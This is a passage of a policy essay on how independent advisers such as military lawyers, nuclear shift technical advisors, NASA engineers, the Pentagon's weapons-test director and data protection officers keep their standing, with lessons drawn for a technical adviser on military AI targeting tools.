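Whom the lawyers worked for also seems to have mattered. Beaver and the staff judge advocate in Afghanistan, who both supported harsh techniques, worked directly for commanders who wanted intelligence. The lawyers who objected mostly worked elsewhere. This fits Cohen's worry about commanders who rate their own lawyers, but there were few cases, and the objectors were also more senior and had more colleagues to consult. The type of post did not determine a lawyer's position either, since Haynes, Walker and Mora did not all agree, though all three were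 general counsels chosen by the same president.

### The objection from civilian control

Sulmasy and Yoo thought the military lawyers had resisted too much. Yoo was defending his own side of the dispute, and Sulmasy was a judge advocate in the Coast Guard. They used the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who may have different aims and is hard to supervise. On their account, the president is the principal and the military is the agent. An agent who dislikes an instruction can gain freedom by bringing in other authorities and playing them off against one another.

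They thought some judge advocates had done this by lobbying Congress against the commissions, encouraging private lawyers to sue, and appealing to unwritten international law. They argued that civilian leaders could have responded by narrowing the judge advocates' discretion, cutting their budget, removing those who resisted, or giving civilian lawyers clearer authority over them.

The argument has some force. Military lawyers, unlike elected leaders, do not answer to voters, and when the law is unsettled, a lawyer's reading of it will partly reflect personal preferences. But several of the article's factual claims rely on press reports and are hedged with "apparently". The article also concedes that the resistance had little success, since Congress wrote the president's commissions into law in 2006.

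Yoo (2009) made the case again in a law review article. The historian Richard Kohn disagreed, and his disagreement carries weight because Sulmasy and Yoo had relied on his warnings that civilian control was weakening. Kohn (2009), *Comment on Professor Yoo, Administration of War*, argued that the Constitution divides control of the military among the president, Congress and the courts, so an officer who testifies truthfully to Congress or defends a client in court is complying with civilian control. Congress had protected military lawyers' independent advice by statute in 2004. Kohn knew of no other scholar who counted the lawyers' testimony and court arguments as evasion. His defense does not cover the most serious accusation, that a serving officer secretly urged outsiders to sue the government.

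Kramer and Schmitt (2008), in *Lawyers on horseback*, replied that judge advocates strengthen civilian control because they are well placed to ensure that forces in the field understand and follow civilian leaders' wishes. Both taught at the Naval War College, and Kramer was a serving Army judge advocate. They also said that critics who saw lawyers as an obstacle lacked operational experience, but that claim does not answer the constitutional argument.

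Sulmasy and Yoo's objection applies less to a technical adviser. They contrast disputed questions of law with "mere technical questions, such as the performance of weapons systems", on which they expect civilians to defer more to military expertise. An adviser who reports a targeting tool's error rate is answering such a technical question, even though the commander decides whether to accept the risk. But an official who wants to ignore the finding can call it a preference, much as Yoo told Mora that his objection was only policy. A rule that gives advisers standing on technical questions must therefore name someone other than the approving official to decide which questions are technical.

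## Case history: US military lawyers since 2025

Since February 2025 the Trump administration has taken steps that resemble every measure for reining in military lawyers in Sulmasy and Yoo's 2007 article, from dismissal to tighter civilian control. That does not necessarily mean anyone was following the article, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has given his own reasons. The period is a good test of how well the lawyers' protections work when the person in charge distrusts them.

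Much of the public evidence about the military operations comes from anonymous officials, and most of the lawyers who spoke openly were retired judge advocates who opposed the policy.

### Two dismissals and an executive order

On February 18, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that makes his own and the attorney general's legal opinions "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Anyone in the executive branch needs permission from one of them to present a different interpretation as the position of the United States. In *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?*, Maurer (2025) argues that once the president had called an order lawful, a staff judge advocate could no longer advise a commander to disobey it.

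The text may be narrower than that. A lawyer who tells a commander in private that the attorney general is wrong is giving advice, and arguably not stating the government's position, but few lawyers would risk their careers on that distinction. The rule also had a precedent. Opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel already bound the executive branch, which is how the military's lawyers lost the argument over interrogation in 2003.

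Three days later Hegseth dismissed the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. An acting officer already held the Navy's post, as two former government lawyers point out in Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight* (2025), though many accounts count three dismissals. The article also cites CNN's reporting that Berger had raised concerns about the legality of some administration policies.

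Hegseth told Fox News that he wanted "sound constitutional advice" from lawyers who did not set out to be "roadblocks", Maurer reported that March. Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) reports that he also spoke of "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

There is a reasonable argument behind the word. Voters elect the president, not lawyers. A lawyer who presents a policy preference as a legal finding can delay a lawful order, and cautious lawyers rarely suffer for the delays they cause. But applying this argument to Berger and Plummer would require an example of a lawful order that either had blocked, and the department offered little justification at all. They were also badly placed to block one because, as West explains, Judge Advocates General advise the leaders of their service on matters such as personnel,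 legislation and litigation, and do not advise field commanders on operations.

They do control the profession below them, including who goes to which post. West expects the dismissals to make junior lawyers keep their objections to themselves. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and unraised objections leave no record. A technical adviser would face the same charge of holding up orders even sooner. An adviser who asks for two weeks of winter trials before a headquarters uses a targeting tool really is holding up an order, and usually has no law to cite.

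Replacing Berger and Plummer took a long time. The Air Force's acting chief lawyer stepped away in October 2025, and a former Air Force lawyer told Defense One (2025) that the vacancy was delaying assignments and hurting morale. By May 2026 the Senate had confirmed two National Guard lawyers for the Army and Air Force posts. A Marine general had been running the Navy's legal corps since August 2025. All three successors held two stars, one fewer than Berger and Plummer.

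### An objection before the first strike

In the summer of 2025, Trump secretly directed the military to use force against certain Latin American drug cartels. In August, Hegseth signed an order to sink suspected smuggling boats and kill their crews. Officials described both orders to The Intercept for its article *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*.

That same month the staff judge advocate at Southern Command, the headquarters in Miami that oversees US operations in Latin America, reportedly warned that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose the service members involved to legal action. His superiors went ahead. The account comes from unnamed sources who spoke to NBC. *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump's 'drug boat' strikes*, in The Independent, repeats it and includes a denial from Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's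 chief spokesman, who said that no Pentagon lawyer with knowledge of the operations had raised concerns with any attorney in the chain of command about the legality of the strikes so far.

Parnell probably meant to reject the whole story, but his wording does not rule out a warning that the lawyer gave to a commander or gave before the first strike.

The Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion supporting the strikes. It reportedly argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that drug cargoes are lawful targets because they fund the cartels' side. Officials told The Intercept that the opinion's author signed it days after the first attack. The department maintains that the strikes comply with US and international law. According to Maurer, most experts who have written about the strikes disagree, mainly because they do not accept that an armed conflict exists.

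The two former government lawyers describe how such a decision normally proceeds. The president asks the regional headquarters for a written plan, and the National Security Council's lawyers bring together senior lawyers from the departments concerned. The State Department leads on international law and the Justice Department on the Constitution, and the group writes down its conclusions. Judge advocates then check the orders as they pass down the chain. The two lawyers say they do not know who took part in planning the boat strikes. They find it hard to imagine career lawyers endorsing the result, and infer from this that the process failed. This is weak evidence, because Beaver's 2002 brief showed a military lawyer can endorse a plan that most colleagues think illegal.

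Maurer makes a similar inference but separates four possibilities. The lawyers may have been left out, ignored, drawn into groupthink, or told to accept a conclusion from above. Later reporting suggests that more than one of these happened, at different headquarters.

### The lawyer in the operations room

On September 2, 2025, Joint Special Operations Command attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean whose crew the administration linked to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the command, directed the attack from an operations center at Fort Bragg. Two men survived and pulled themselves onto the overturned hull. About 45 minutes later, Bradley ordered a second attack, which killed them. The two attacks killed eleven people.

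A spokesperson for Special Operations Command said on the record that during the strike Bradley "sought advice from his lawyer and then made a decision". The lawyer was his staff judge advocate, but what she advised is much less certain. An anonymous lawmaker told The Intercept that Bradley had said in a classified briefing that she judged a second strike lawful and that, after some initial debate, nobody in the room dissented. The public therefore has only a third-hand account of her advice, and it came through Bradley, whose decision it would help to excuse. The command would not let reporters interview her.

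Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, it is dishonorable and inhumane to attack people left helpless by a shipwreck. An official familiar with Bradley's thinking said Bradley had not taken the men's waving as a surrender. Four former judge advocates rejected this defense, which is also irrelevant because shipwrecked people do not have to surrender to be protected. In December the White House confirmed the second strike, called it lawful and said Bradley, not Hegseth, had ordered it (Bloomberg Government, *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike*, 2025).

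If the spokesperson is right, Bradley did what a duty to consult would have required. He also had far more time than the thirty seconds General Murray worried about. Perhaps his lawyer objected and he overruled her, or perhaps she agreed. She may also have had only a narrow question to answer. The president and Hegseth had already decided that the boats and their crews were targets, so she was left to advise on whether these two men still were.

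Todd Huntley, a former Navy judge advocate who advised special operations units, told The Intercept that a commander who comes to think his lawyer always says "no" will typically have the lawyer reassigned. This would produce something like capture without anyone changing their mind, because over a campaign of many months the lawyers who remain will mostly be those who have not broken with the commander.

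Having lawyers present also helps officials defend their decisions in public. Hegseth later praised the command's "deliberative process" and said legal work was part of what tied every boat to a terrorist organization.

The advice may still have had some effect. In October, US forces rescued two survivors of one attack and sent them home, and after another they alerted Mexico's navy to a man clinging to wreckage. One unnamed official thought this proved that the military knew the September killings were wrong. But Joint Special Operations Command had changed commanders in September, and the new commander may have decided differently.

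By August 2026 the strikes had killed more than 220 people, according to The Intercept (2026). Its unnamed sources said that a Pentagon review of the 2025 attacks had counted no civilians among the dead. Human Rights Watch (2026) saw signs of "a real breakdown in command safeguards". Newsday (2026) reported that in May the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of whether the strikes had followed the military's six-phase targeting process. The evaluation could establish which steps the staff completed, but staff can complete every step and still approve an unlawful target.

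### Why a lawyer lower down can do little

Six months before the first strike, Maurer had explained why lawyers at operational headquarters would do little to stop an unlawful order from the top. He imagined a general commanding an airborne division. If she is drafting her own order, her lawyers review it before it goes out, and she can change it.

Under military law, a commander who doubts that a superior's order is legal is supposed to presume that it is. Her staff judge advocate can pass the question up through the lawyers at each higher headquarters to the lawyer who advises the person who issued the order. If that lawyer has already approved the order, the staff judge advocate's job is to calm her doubts. He cannot advise her on whether to disobey, because his client is the Defense Department and helping her disobey could be a crime. Military defense lawyers are not allowed to advise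 her either until someone has begun formal action against her.

On this account, an objection is effective only at the level where the order originates. Southern Command's lawyer was near the top of the chain of command, but the decision came from a higher level.

The same would apply to AI. If a defense secretary ordered every regional headquarters to adopt one targeting tool, the technical adviser at each headquarters could ask whether anyone had tested it in snow, but could not reopen the decision. The secretary's own adviser would be the one able to influence that decision. Local advisers would still have some influence over how their own staff used the tool, much as a lawyer can still advise on survivors after someone else has approved the campaign.

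Maurer adds that no statute requires lawyers at operational headquarters in the first place. A defense secretary could remove them with an administrative directive.

### Six hundred lawyers on loan

Hegseth has used a milder version of that power. In August 2025 he authorized up to 600 judge advocates to work for the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, for renewable six-month terms. That is about 12 percent of the number of judge advocates on active duty, although some of the 600 come from the reserves. *Why It's Wrong to Involuntarily Mobilize Reserve JAGs for Immigration Cases* (Turley and Ewers 2026) objects that federal law allows the military to call up reservists involuntarily only for war or a national emergency.

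Dozens more went to work as federal prosecutors in Minnesota, Washington and Tennessee. West describes one whom a judge in Minnesota held in contempt in February 2026, after the government repeatedly failed to obey court orders. The lawyer had never practiced in federal court and had received nearly 130 cases in a month.

West argues that these assignments break the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the military from enforcing civilian law. Supporters reply that judge advocates have assisted federal prosecutors for years. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the wider role gives them "great experience and training". His colleague Pat Fallon said Hegseth considers the homeland mission essential and needs the extra lawyers for it. Both spoke in June 2026 (Government Executive, *House panel rejects bid to keep military lawyers focused on military work*,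 2026).

Whatever the merits of such assignments, a secretary who can send a lawyer to an immigration court for six months can influence that lawyer's advice without interfering with it directly. West does not claim that the department singled out lawyers who had objected, but a lawyer deciding whether to object would know that it could.

### The Pentagon's case for reorganizing

On March 11, 2026, Hegseth called for a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the military's legal offices. *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026) gives the official account of his reasons. Hegseth said that over more than 20 years the offices had grown "bloated, duplicative", "muddied lines of authority", and pulled judge advocates away from "advising commanders in the fight". He said commanders needed "agile, independent, dead-on legal advice that enables decisive action",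 and that civilian lawyers should take over work such as real estate and civilian personnel so that military lawyers could concentrate on war.

The Defense Department's memo of the same date makes the case more soberly, describing unclear reporting lines and a shortage of military lawyers for operations, partly because they were doing work that civilians could do. It requires every recommendation to preserve the independence of the Judge Advocates General. Their opinions on military subjects, including the law of armed conflict, are to be dispositive, although they must coordinate those opinions with their service's General Counsel. A service secretary may also recommend a Judge Advocate General for a third star, which would restore the lost rank but make it depend on the secretary's favor.

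Some of this has support outside the Pentagon. Aaron Brynildson, a law professor and former judge advocate, agreed in Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) that civilians could do some of the work better and that responsibilities needed clarifying. He wanted to keep the same number of judge advocates and place them closer to commanders.

The complaint about bloat is harder to assess because staffing totals don't show whether work was duplicated. The Air Force told Defense One that it had 1,236 judge advocates, nine more than a year before. The Navy had about 1,030, up from roughly 1,000, while its civilian legal staff had fallen from about 700 to about 550. These figures suggest that the legal offices had been losing the civilians who were supposed to take on the extra work.

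Hegseth's policies also conflict with each other. His memo assigns litigation in federal courts to civilian lawyers, yet he had approved sending military lawyers to do it. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, called the message hypocritical. An anonymous serving insider suspected that the real aim was to shift decisions to the politically appointed General Counsels. That suspicion fits poorly with the memo, which leaves operational law with the judge advocates. It fits better with the executive order, which gives political leaders the final say whichever office writes the opinion.

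The memo gave the services 45 days to report and six months, until September 11, 2026, to make the changes. At least one service submitted a plan, according to an insider, but the department declined to describe the review's findings.

By then Hegseth had ordered another review. In a May 8 memo he set up a panel under Earl Matthews, the department's General Counsel, to examine the whole military legal system with no end date. The panel sends Hegseth its recommendations as it completes them. He had earlier gutted a panel Congress had created to oversee the same legal offices. The department declined to release the memo, but Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* quotes his assurance that the review was "not about diminishing the essential role" of the lawyers. Lepper said that Hegseth was taking oversight away from Congress.

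Lepper added that serving judge advocates had told him nobody was asking for their views on the boat strikes or the Iran war, and that they received finished legal opinions to carry out. His account is secondhand, and he is a critic whom reporters quote often, so articles repeating it should count as one source. It matches the last of Maurer's four possibilities.

Departures are even harder to interpret. In July 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that he would retire nearly a year early. He told Rutledge (2026), in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, that he had lived apart from his wife for two years and wanted to put his family first. Jane Dalton held the same post in 2002, when her superiors told her to stop reviewing the interrogation request, but Widmar's explanation is sufficient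 unless other evidence appears.

### Congress responds

Congress has passed one protection since the dismissals, Senator Elizabeth Warren's five-day rule on explaining such removals. A former judge advocate interviewed by Defense One expected the department to cite a generic reason. The services often give only "loss of trust and confidence" as the reason for a dismissal, which might well satisfy the rule.

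*Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Crow, 2026) would have limited judge advocates to cases with a "substantial nexus" to the armed forces' own functions. The House Armed Services Committee rejected it on June 4, 2026, by 31 votes to 26. The Senate committee's version of the same annual defense bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to study the loan of military lawyers to civilian roles and its effect on morale and readiness, according to *Pentagon's use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* (Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). *Congress wants answers on Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (Novelly, 2026) describes that provision as bipartisan. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists debate on the House floor but no final law, so neither chamber's wording yet binds the department.

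### Which protections held

The non-interference clause may not have been breached, if it is read narrowly. Southern Command's lawyer and Bradley's lawyer both reportedly gave their advice, and nobody has said that a superior stopped either of them from speaking. Overruling a lawyer is not interference in the ordinary sense. The two former government lawyers think the dismissals themselves probably breached the clause, because they punished independent advice. That reading fits the clause's purpose, but nobody has been held accountable for a breach.

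The law did not protect the tenure of Judge Advocates General, so Hegseth could remove two of them in one evening. If he did the same today, he would have to write a letter about it afterwards. West wants Congress to allow removal only for good cause. Under that rule, Hegseth would have had to name the orders that Berger and Plummer had obstructed, or keep both officers in their posts.

Military lawyers' assignments were no better protected than their tenure. The services' regulations allowed judge advocates to work as prosecutors only in cases with a military connection, but the department assigned dozens to cases that had none. West proposes giving the Judge Advocates General sole authority over their lawyers' postings. This would help only if a secretary could not replace the Judge Advocates General at will, so the two reforms are needed together.

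Departments consulted one another before a new kind of strike only by custom. An administration that preferred to decide first could skip this step without breaking any statute that the former government lawyers cite. Officials also had no obligation to follow the advice they received, or even to answer it. This last gap is the easiest to close with a rule, which could require anyone who overrules an adviser to sign a written reason.

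Nobody outside the government knows whether the lawyers put anything on file. The Intercept raised the possibility that Bradley's lawyer wrote a memo about her concerns, and Senator Jack Reed has asked for the orders, the unedited video and the chat logs from September 2. If such a memo exists, it could still become public, as the military lawyers' memos of 2003 did.

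## Engineers and other specialists with formal standing

A technical adviser on AI would start without the treaty, statutes and old profession that support military lawyers. The adviser's work would be closer to that of four existing posts, whose holders watch over nuclear reactors, check spacecraft, report on whether weapons work, and advise on the use of personal data.

### An engineer with no controls to touch

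Early on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. The first person to suspect the valve was a supervisor who came in for the next shift, more than two hours after it stuck.

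The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, required every plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty by January 1, 1980. Doane (2021), in *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*, describes the original terms. The adviser needed a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how that plant behaves in an accident. The adviser was to tell the shift supervisor what might be wrong and what to do about it, but not to operate the controls or command the crew. The supervisor did not have to follow the advice or answer it, so the adviser's formal standing was little more than a right to speak.

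The argument for a separate person is that people who misunderstand a situation tend not to notice their mistake. NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) draws on the psychologist James Reason's work on simulated emergencies in which operators misdiagnosed the problem. The operators never noticed their own errors, but people who came to the situation fresh did. An operator who turns the wrong switch can see that the result is not what he intended, but one who has misunderstood the situation sees his actions going to plan. Likewise, a commander who has misread a test report will not think to ask for help.

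### One person, two jobs

The NRC meant the post to last only until plants had better-trained operators and better control rooms, but it never set a standard for either. In 1982 its advisory committee on reactor safety supported merging the post with an operator's, and the committee later observed that this was a move away from an adviser independent of the operations staff, according to NRC correspondence. One member, Jesse Ebersole, disagreed in 1984 because he thought a third party with a different perspective would have prevented some accidents.

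In October 1985 the NRC let plants either keep a separate adviser or give the duties to one of the senior operators already required on each shift, provided that operator had a suitable degree or an engineer's license. The NRC said it preferred combining the roles, because an operator would know the plant thoroughly and train with the crew, and the crew would be more likely to believe one of its own members. Plants that combined the roles also needed one fewer engineer on each shift.

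In 1991 the NRC's staff surveyed what plants had done. Partlow (1992), in *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader*, enclosed the results in a letter to one plant's owner. Of 111 reactors, 32 had merged the post and 79 had kept a separate adviser. At 20 of those 79, the adviser was only on call, sometimes for 24 hours at a stretch with a bed on site, and usually had to reach the control room within ten minutes of trouble starting. That left 59 reactors, a little over half of the total, with a separate adviser on shift. At several plants the staff seemed to have little confidence in the adviser, and many plants trained advisers apart from the crews they would have to persuade.

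Plants also gave the advisers other duties. Vermont Yankee made its adviser the leader of the fire brigade. Partlow replied that the two duties conflicted, since a fire can cause the kind of accident the adviser is there to assess. But he let the arrangement stand for the time being because the NRC was reviewing its whole policy on the post. In June 1991, lightning cut off outside power and normal telephones at the Yankee-Rowe plant. Once the reactor was stable, the supervisor sent the adviser to another station to telephone the plant manager.

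Each plant's owner decided who appraised its advisers. Some owners put advisers under operations managers, and others put them under a separate reporting chain. In *Strange trip at Susquehanna nuclear power plant*, published on the site of the campaign group TMIA, a former adviser recalls that the advisers at Grand Gulf reported to him when he was supervisor of reactor engineering. The NRC's staff thought a separate chain might make advisers more objective but could make crews less willing to accept them. Shapiro found the same tension among analysts in government agencies.

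The 1992 study suggests that the merger did harm. NRC teams visited plants soon after 17 serious events, interviewed the operators on duty, and concluded that the merged post impaired crews. When a senior operator switched to advising, the remaining senior operators had too much to do, and the adviser had often been too involved in the work to see it afresh. At Dresden, in Illinois, the operator who became the adviser spent much of the emergency notifying state and local officials by telephone.

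The investigators rated 16 of the events by how well the crew recovered, and their discussion of staffing identifies the type of adviser in ten of them. In six, an operator doubled as adviser, and all six crews were among the less successful. The other four had a separate adviser, and three of those crews were among the more successful. These results are weaker evidence for a separate adviser than they appear to be, because five of the six events in which an operator doubled as adviser happened at plants run by one company, Commonwealth Edison, every less successful crew in the study had also been working with faulty procedures, and the investigators had not chosen the events at random.

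Sometimes the help came from someone other than the separate adviser. At Crystal River, in Florida, the adviser joined the search for the cause of a pressure drop, but a manager who was there for the reactor's startup suggested which valve to close. At Catawba, in South Carolina, the crew corrected a wrong diagnosis because an engineer who had come into the control room on other business remembered a relevant NRC notice. Both the manager and the engineer had expertise and had not been running the reactor.

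### The view from another room

Researchers at Halden, a reactor research project in Norway, have studied advisers in a simulated control room. Bye (2020), in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators*, reports that an adviser helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crew's performance in general. This was probably because the adviser worked as a member of the team and the shift supervisor gave him tasks. An adviser who watched by video from another room seemed to have a better overview.

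A follow-up experiment tested this by placing advisers at the supervisor's desk, at the next desk with their own displays, or in a separate room with displays. Bley, a reactor risk specialist on the NRC's advisory committee, wrote in *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor* that the researchers saw groupthink, in which a team stops questioning its own view, in both arrangements that put the adviser in the control room. They did not see it when the adviser was in the separate room. The crews preferred having the adviser beside them to help.

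The experiment weakens the idea that advisers do best when they work among the operational staff. Working there helps an adviser learn what is going on, but it also lets the official use the adviser as extra staff. At the regional headquarters that wants an AI targeting tool, an adviser who sits with the analysts will probably end up fixing their software. Bley gives no figures for the size of the effect. The NRC's staff gave the groupthink in the simulator little weight because it did no damage, but Bley thought that was luck.

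His support for the adviser also rests on his years in the nuclear Navy. He recalls that senior officers often helped a crew in trouble recover by watching and offering hints, but that things often went badly when they took over the watch themselves.

In 2021 the NRC's staff allowed a reactor design to do without the adviser for the first time. A NuScale plant would run up to 12 small reactors with two senior operators and one other operator. Software would continuously track the safety functions that an adviser at an older plant checks by hand, and each reactor could stay safe for at least 72 hours without anyone taking action. Bley agreed because operators could shut down a reactor that confused them, but he warned against treating the decision as a precedent.

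The NRC has since written a looser requirement into a new licensing route for commercial reactors, which took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires an applicant to describe how engineering expertise will be available to the crew in situations outside its procedures or training. NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) allows the engineer to be off site, and the response time is then how long the engineer takes to answer a request.

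In 46 years the requirement has changed from having an adviser on duty to having one the crew may call. That can be reasonable for a reactor that stays safe without operators' intervention. But the operators at Three Mile Island would not have called anyone about the valve, because they thought they understood the problem.

### The engineers NASA overruled

Bley compared the reaction to the Halden result with NASA's reasoning before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up on January 28, 1986. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had come back from earlier flights partly eroded, and managers took the absence of a complete failure as proof of a safety margin.

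The night before the Challenger launch, with a hard frost forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against flying. Cold stiffened the seals, and the engineers had no experience of a launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA officials on the conference call objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers then voted, without the engineers, to recommend launching. NASA's booster managers did not tell the officials in charge of the launch about the engineers' objection, and the launch went ahead, killing all seven astronauts.

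The engineers had been asked, and they had given the right answer. Their advice failed because it had to pass through people who could stop it, first at the supplier and then at NASA. The officials who approved the launch never heard the engineers' objection. The same could happen with AI if a supplier's engineers know that a tool fails in snow but their managers decide what to tell the customer.

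NASA set up a new safety office that reported to its administrator. On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers turned down or cancelled the requests. *Columbia* broke up on its way home on February 1, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind *Challenger* "have not been fixed". It had expected to find a vigorous safety organization, but it found overconfident managers and engineers who had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

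The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and decide every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The waiver power matters most because a requirement does not bind a program manager who can waive it when it becomes inconvenient.

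The board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, also wanted an institution because he did not trust good intentions to last. NASA had just had a dispute over whether to send a crew to the International Space Station. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that he told Congress the system had not dealt with the dispute on its own, and that he did not want to rely on managers stepping in "when cost and schedule pressures have resumed".

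### How a dissent goes up

NASA first created a separate network of specialists to hold the new authority. After a change of administrator in 2005, it moved the authority into its existing engineering departments, which is less than the board had asked for. The people who hold it now work on projects but answer to their own department and, above it, to a senior official at headquarters. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) lists engineering, safety, and health as the three branches of the authority. Project managers need the relevant authority's agreement to accept a significant remaining risk to people. This is close to concurrence, because a manager who disagrees has to take the matter to a higher official.

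The three authorities also handle formal dissents. Anyone at NASA can raise one if they think a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review. An informal disagreement becomes a formal dissent after the parties have consulted and written down their positions. It can then go up level by level, as far as the administrator. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an earlier set of training slides, excluded disagreements such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." A dissent needed a sound rationale, and the person had to ask specifically for a record and a decision.

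This threshold keeps the process from being overloaded, but it relies heavily on the courage of the person who objects. The rule against retribution may help, though an engineer who still has to work with the project manager next week could easily conclude that he can live with the decision.

The best-known test of the arrangement came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after *Columbia*. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, went on record against launching because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and both men agreed not to appeal further. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

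The safe return does not show that Griffin was right, just as earlier safe flights with eroded seals did not show that the boosters were safe. But the procedure worked as it should. The person who took the risk had heard the objection, gave his reason, and put his name to the decision, none of which happened in 1986.

It is less certain that the arrangement still works as well. In February 2017 NASA began to review whether the authorities were meeting the board's intent, as part of a wider assessment of its business services. NASA's *Business Services Assessment (BSA) Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), a set of minutes, shows managers considering options for the arrangement. Judging the authorities in a review of business services is risky, because part of their purpose is to slow things down.

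### The Pentagon's test office

In the early 1980s the US armed services mostly tested their own weapons and reported the results to their superiors, and critics in Congress thought the services were too lenient when testing weapons they wanted to buy. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to report on whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them in realistic conditions. The Defense Department had not wanted the post and did not fill it until 1985.

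The Director has the strongest formal position of the four. The president appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director reports directly to the secretary of defense, so no one in between can edit the findings, and sends Congress an annual report. By law, a major weapons program cannot move past low-rate production until the Director has reported whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

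The law gives the Director different powers over testing and buying a weapon, and a rule for AI could make a similar distinction. The Director decides whether the testing is good enough, because realistic tests of a major weapon may not start until the Director has approved the plan. The Director only advises on whether to buy the weapon, and the department can go ahead after a bad report. Under a similar rule for AI, the commander at the headquarters with the snowbound command area would need an adviser's agreement on what counts as an adequate trial, but would still decide whether to accept the results.

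An early success came in August 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, after it did poorly in realistic tests. The program had already cost about $1.8 billion. The Director's reports probably contributed to the decision, though the gun had many other critics by then.

The F-35 fighter shows how a department can get around the production rule. The department did not approve full-rate production until March 2024, after the Director had received the last test results and reported on them. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft, all classed as low-rate production.

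### Forty-six people

On May 28, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, a reduction of about half. The order also ended the office's contractor support, which had supplied much of its statistical expertise. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

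Congress created a central office to oversee the services' weapons tests because it did not trust them to judge their own weapons. The office can duplicate the work of the services' own test agencies, which is a reason to cut it back, but doing so also reduces the independent check on the services.

The cut came at a bad time for AI, after the department had issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. Such systems need more testing than a gun does, because a supplier can change the model after the trial, and they need testers who understand statistics. The office had about 250 programs on its oversight list. The cut raised the load from fewer than three programs per staff member to more than five, and the office lost its contractors as well.

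Nobody knows how many AI tests did not take place as a result, and the number may never be clear. The production rule covers only the largest programs, and the department buys much of its AI as software that falls outside them. Even with 94 people, the office would not have scrutinized software that nobody had put on its list. The cut probably did the most harm to the capacity to add such systems to the list. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would give the office new duties on AI, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office by two-thirds.

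The law that protects the office deals mainly with the Director, and it requires "sufficient" staff without setting a number. Hegseth reduced what the office could find out by cutting its staff, without having to dismiss a director or change a finding. Military legal offices similarly lost lawyers to immigration courts. The secretary did not have to change the right to give independent advice in either case.

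### Data protection officers

The fourth post, the data protection officer, did not come out of a disaster. West Germany's federal data protection law of 1977 required many companies to appoint someone to oversee their use of personal data, partly so that the state would not have to supervise every company itself. The European Union adopted the idea in its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. Public authorities must appoint a data protection officer, as must organizations whose main activities involve monitoring people, or handling sensitive data, on a large scale. By 2019 the International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated that 500,000 organizations had registered one.

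A data protection officer has most of the rights that a technical adviser might want. The organization must involve the officer properly and in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, and must supply the resources for the job. It may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. If a planned use of data is likely to put people at risk, the organization must assess the risk in writing and seek the officer's advice. EU regulators expect the organization to record its reasons when it does not follow that advice.

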